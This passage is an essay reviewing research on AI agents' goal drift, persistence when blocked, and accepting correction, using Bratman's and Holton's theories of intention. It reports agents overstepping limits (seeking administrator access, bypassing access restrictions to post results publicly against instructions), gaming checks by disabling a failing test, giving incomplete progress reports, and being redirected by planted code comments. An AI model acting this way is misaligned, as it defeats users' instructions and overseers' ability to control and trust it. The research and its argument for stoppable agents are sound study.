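An agent can also move away from the goal its plan serves. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, called this goal drift and measured it in a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, they instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news reports and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without this pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

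All four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it. A prompt that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift in every model, but it helped less when the agent had to pursue the other goal for a while and then return to its own. Most of the agents drifted more the longer this first phase lasted, and they were worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

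To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of such messages. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

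In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several adopted its behaviour, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A model that keeps to its goal when it works alone may therefore lose it when it continues from the record of an agent that has drifted.

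A low drift score is not always good. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to rank emergency patients by whether they had insurance. Messages and patient deaths put pressure on the agents to rank by how ill the patients were instead, and switching counted as drift. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned ranking. An agent that switched would, like Huckleberry Finn, have failed to stick to its plan but done what most people would prefer.

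Values from training can also lead an agent to abandon its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests of three models on three pairs of values. The agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but seldom gave up security or privacy when instructed to protect them. Comments in the code were enough to make the agents abandon their instructions, so someone who can edit the code could invent a security concern to make an agent disregard a legitimate instruction.

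Sometimes an agent lets a task lapse, like Schwenkler's writer, who never decided to stop writing. *OptionWorld* (2026) followed six assistants through simulated 60-day periods in which they had to keep track of unfinished tasks. In the runs with archived inputs, over a third of the failures occurred even though the last input the assistant acted on still contained the necessary facts. Reminders could restart a task, but the assistant did not always finish it in time.

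### Carrying on when blocked

Other agents keep going after they should have stopped. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models solvable programming tasks and then introduced faults. In one run, the agent had to repair a file that only an administrator could change. Within five steps it had tried to edit the file, seen who owned it, and failed to change the permissions. It kept trying until it ran out of steps, looking for ways to gain administrator access and disabling the failing test.

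For each fault, Chen and colleagues specified what an agent had to observe to have enough evidence that it needed outside help. Agents collected this evidence in 98.6% of the relevant runs, after an average of 7.5 steps out of a maximum of 80. The agents could already end a task honestly by marking their work as unverified. Chen and colleagues also tried giving them a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it.

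| When only outside help could fix the fault | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further actions after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that continued to the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

All the unsafe requests detected in these runs, such as guessing passwords, came after the agent had sufficient evidence. But the model may not have drawn the conclusion from the evidence in its context. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions, which described handing over as acceptable. In ten runs with the tool, agents gave up too early on a fault that would have cleared after a few attempts. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra.

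Two other benchmarks had similar results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used 263 pairs of tasks in which an agent should act in one version and refrain in the other. The best of 17 models got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and on average the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at refraining. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that agents often continue when they lack a tool the task requires.

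Persistence can also lead an agent to exceed its authority. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed for long tasks, that was working on a public benchmark. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a way round them and then submitted its results publicly.

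OpenAI attributes the incident to persistence, which seems to explain the hour's work. But while the model kept trying to publish, it dropped the limit on where to publish because of a document it had read. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and says that training them to remember better kept the model within its instructions for longer. An agent can therefore be too persistent in pursuing a task even as it fails to keep to the task's conditions.

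### Four interruptions to a coding task

The table below applies Bratman's and Holton's criteria to an invented example, though neither philosopher devised his criteria for this kind of case. A user asks an agent to move a company's billing program to a new software library without changing the existing tests. The agent writes a plan and is halfway through it when something happens that might be a reason to reconsider. Because the agent's session may end before it can look back on the decision, the table applies Bratman's no-regret condition to what the user is likely to think afterwards.

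| Event | Holton | Bratman |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails | Reconsider if a good habit would lead to it | The same |
| A document suggests an easier goal | Keep the question closed | Normally the same. If it is already open, keep to the task, because the user would be sorry otherwise |
| The agent writes that the task is pointless | Reconsider only if something has defeated the purpose of the task | Reconsider if this is obvious and there is no special reason to distrust the judgment |
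| The user says to stop | Reconsider, because the purpose depended on the user's wanting the work | The same |

A failed test is ordinary new information, and usually means that the agent has made a mistake in one step, which it can correct without reopening the plan. But if the test shows that the new library cannot calculate tax, the whole plan is in doubt. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of such decisions, based partly on how many later steps depend on the broken one. If ten steps form a single chain, a fault in a randomly chosen step requires the agent to check 5.5 steps on average, including the faulty one. The average is 3 if the steps form two separate chains of five, and 1 if they are independent. The agent should repair the plan when the damage is shallow, replan when it is deep, and abandon the goal when even a new plan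 would not be worth carrying out.

Tewari also counts the losses that changing a plan causes other people. Suppose that patching the billing plan takes 2 units of work, changes 2 steps and gives a result worth 8 units less than a fresh plan would. Replanning takes 4 units of work and changes 8 steps. If nobody else relies on the plan, the total loss is 10 units for patching and 4 for replanning. If colleagues have arranged their work around the plan and each changed step causes them a loss of 2 units, the total is 14 for patching and 20 for replanning, so the agent should patch the plan even though a fresh one would give a better result.

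Tewari argues that as language models reduce the effort of replanning, other people's reliance on a plan becomes the only reason to keep it. Bratman's argument from coordination would then still apply, but his argument from the effort of deliberation would not. However, Tewari's model assumes that whenever replanning succeeds, it produces the best plan available, and the model was checked numerically without running any agents. Paglieri and colleagues' agents did worse when they replanned constantly, although nobody was relying on their plans. An agent whose new plans are unreliable has a reason to keep its old plan even if nobody else relies on it.

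The document might be a note in the project's files saying that the tests are out of date and the program need only start without errors. The agent should not adopt this weaker goal, because whoever wrote the note did not assign the task. But the tests may be out of date, so the agent can check, report what it finds, and leave the user to decide whether to lower the standard.

The third event is harder, because the agent's opinion that the task is pointless may reflect a real change in circumstances. If it has found a notice that the company will close its billing system next month, the work may no longer have a purpose. If it has merely failed several times and then written that the work is not worthwhile, nothing relevant has changed. There is particular reason to distrust its opinion in the second case, because the experiments on drift show that an agent's record can alter what it pursues.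 In either case, the agent can tell the user what it has found and ask whether to continue, since asking takes little of the user's time and a wrong guess could waste days of work.

When the user says to stop, the agent should stop, not just reconsider. It should take only the steps needed to leave the program in a safe state, then report what it has done. Chen and colleagues found that agents often fail to report fully. Another model judged that 35.7% of the messages in which agents handed over blocked tasks gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress.

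### Fixed rules and legitimate correction

The case for fixed rules against reopening a plan is strongest when the agent reads text from many sources. An agent that weighs every suggestion on its merits gives anyone who can write to it a chance to redirect it, and a misleading code comment may look as reasonable as a true one. An agent with a rule that no document can change its task doesn't need to judge how persuasive a document is. Holton gives much the same reason for people not to debate whether to give in to a craving. Arike and colleagues' results provide some support for fixed rules, since agents drifted less when a firmer prompt told them to ignore the competing goal.

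The argument against holding an agent to its plan is that the designer may have chosen the wrong goal or failed to foresee how the work would go. A rule that protects an agent from manipulation can also stop it from considering evidence that it is blocked, and Chen and colleagues' agents ignored such evidence even without a rule like this. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, meaning they may not accept correction from the people responsible for them. An agent pursuing a harmful goal does less damage if it loses track of that goal.

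It is therefore important not to classify a legitimate correction as temptation. An instruction to stop has some of the signs of temptation, since the designer can foresee it and it draws the agent away from its plan just when the work seems to be going well. Bratman's test could even support carrying on, if the agent predicts that the user will be glad to have the finished program. But Bratman's and Holton's criteria concern people who made their own resolutions, and here the user set the task. The user is more like someone who was promised something and can release the other person from the promise. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the agent's commitment should be relative to the user still wanting the work.

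An agent that resisted such instructions would also keep people from correcting mistakes that the agent cannot recognise. If its goal is wrong, its judgment that it should finish is likely to be wrong too.

The agent still has to tell a real correction from a forged one. Suppose that stopping needlessly does 2 units of harm and ignoring a real instruction to stop does 20. If *f* is the proportion of stop instructions that are forged, obeying them does 2*f* units of harm on average and ignoring them does 20(1 − *f*). Obeying is better unless more than 10 in 11 are forged. The figures would be very different for an instruction to send the customer records to a new address, because obeying a forged one could do great harm. So a designer can reasonably make an agent easy to stop and much harder to redirect, requiring new goals to come from the user or operator through a channel that nobody can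 imitate by putting text in a document.

The evidence suggests that an agent can be both steady and open to correction. In another of Menon and colleagues' experiments, after an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. GPT-5.1 adopted the new goal immediately, and it was also among the models that best resisted drift inherited from another agent. Qwen3-235B readily inherited such drift, yet consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Both failures could come from copying the pattern already in the context. If so, following current instructions more reliably could make a model both steadier and more open to correction.

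*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller corrections, in which users added to, revised or withdrew part of a request while an agent was using a website. When the user added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest completed about 23%. Agents did better when they received the correction than in comparison runs where they never received it, but this doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were due to the interruption and how many to the difficulty of the tasks. The study did not test an instruction to stop.

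Researchers have also tried having something other than the model decide when to reopen a plan. Chen and colleagues wrote a monitor that looked for patterns of failure in the agent's record and, when it found one, reminded the agent to review its remaining options. This works much like an override on Bratman's filter. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, which seldom used the tool for handing over, the monitor raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. It barely changed the success rate on tasks without faults. After its own incident, OpenAI introduced a monitor that follows a model's work from start to finish and can pause it so that the user can decide whether the model should continue.

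Written plans can also help people correct an agent, because a person can read the plan and replace it without having to argue with the agent. After training, Paglieri and colleagues' agent could follow plans that people wrote for it, and with their help it collected diamonds in Crafter, which it never did alone.

### Where the comparison with people is weak

Some of these results resemble human temptation. Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goals at the end of a run, and the models that drifted most also misstated their goals most often, which looks like judgment shift. Some of Menon and colleagues' agents seemed to identify the right goal but still failed to pursue it, which looks like akrasia. But both teams measured behaviour, and Arike and colleagues say they make no claims about the agents' internal states.

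The causes also seem to differ. The diner's desire for wine grows during dinner and is gone by morning, so she can protect herself by waiting. If an agent drifts because it imitates the earlier actions in its record, waiting does not help, and each further step gives it more to imitate. A fresh copy of the model with the original instructions and a clean record might do better, an option the diner does not have.

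Designers also cannot assume that agents share people's weaknesses. People tend to stay with a goal after a better one is available. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment on this tendency, in which participants filled a net with one kind of sea animal and could abandon it for another. Most of the models tested differed from people in how long they persisted. A habit of reconsidering that suits people may therefore make one model keep a goal too long and another drop it too easily, so designers need to test it on the model they plan to use.
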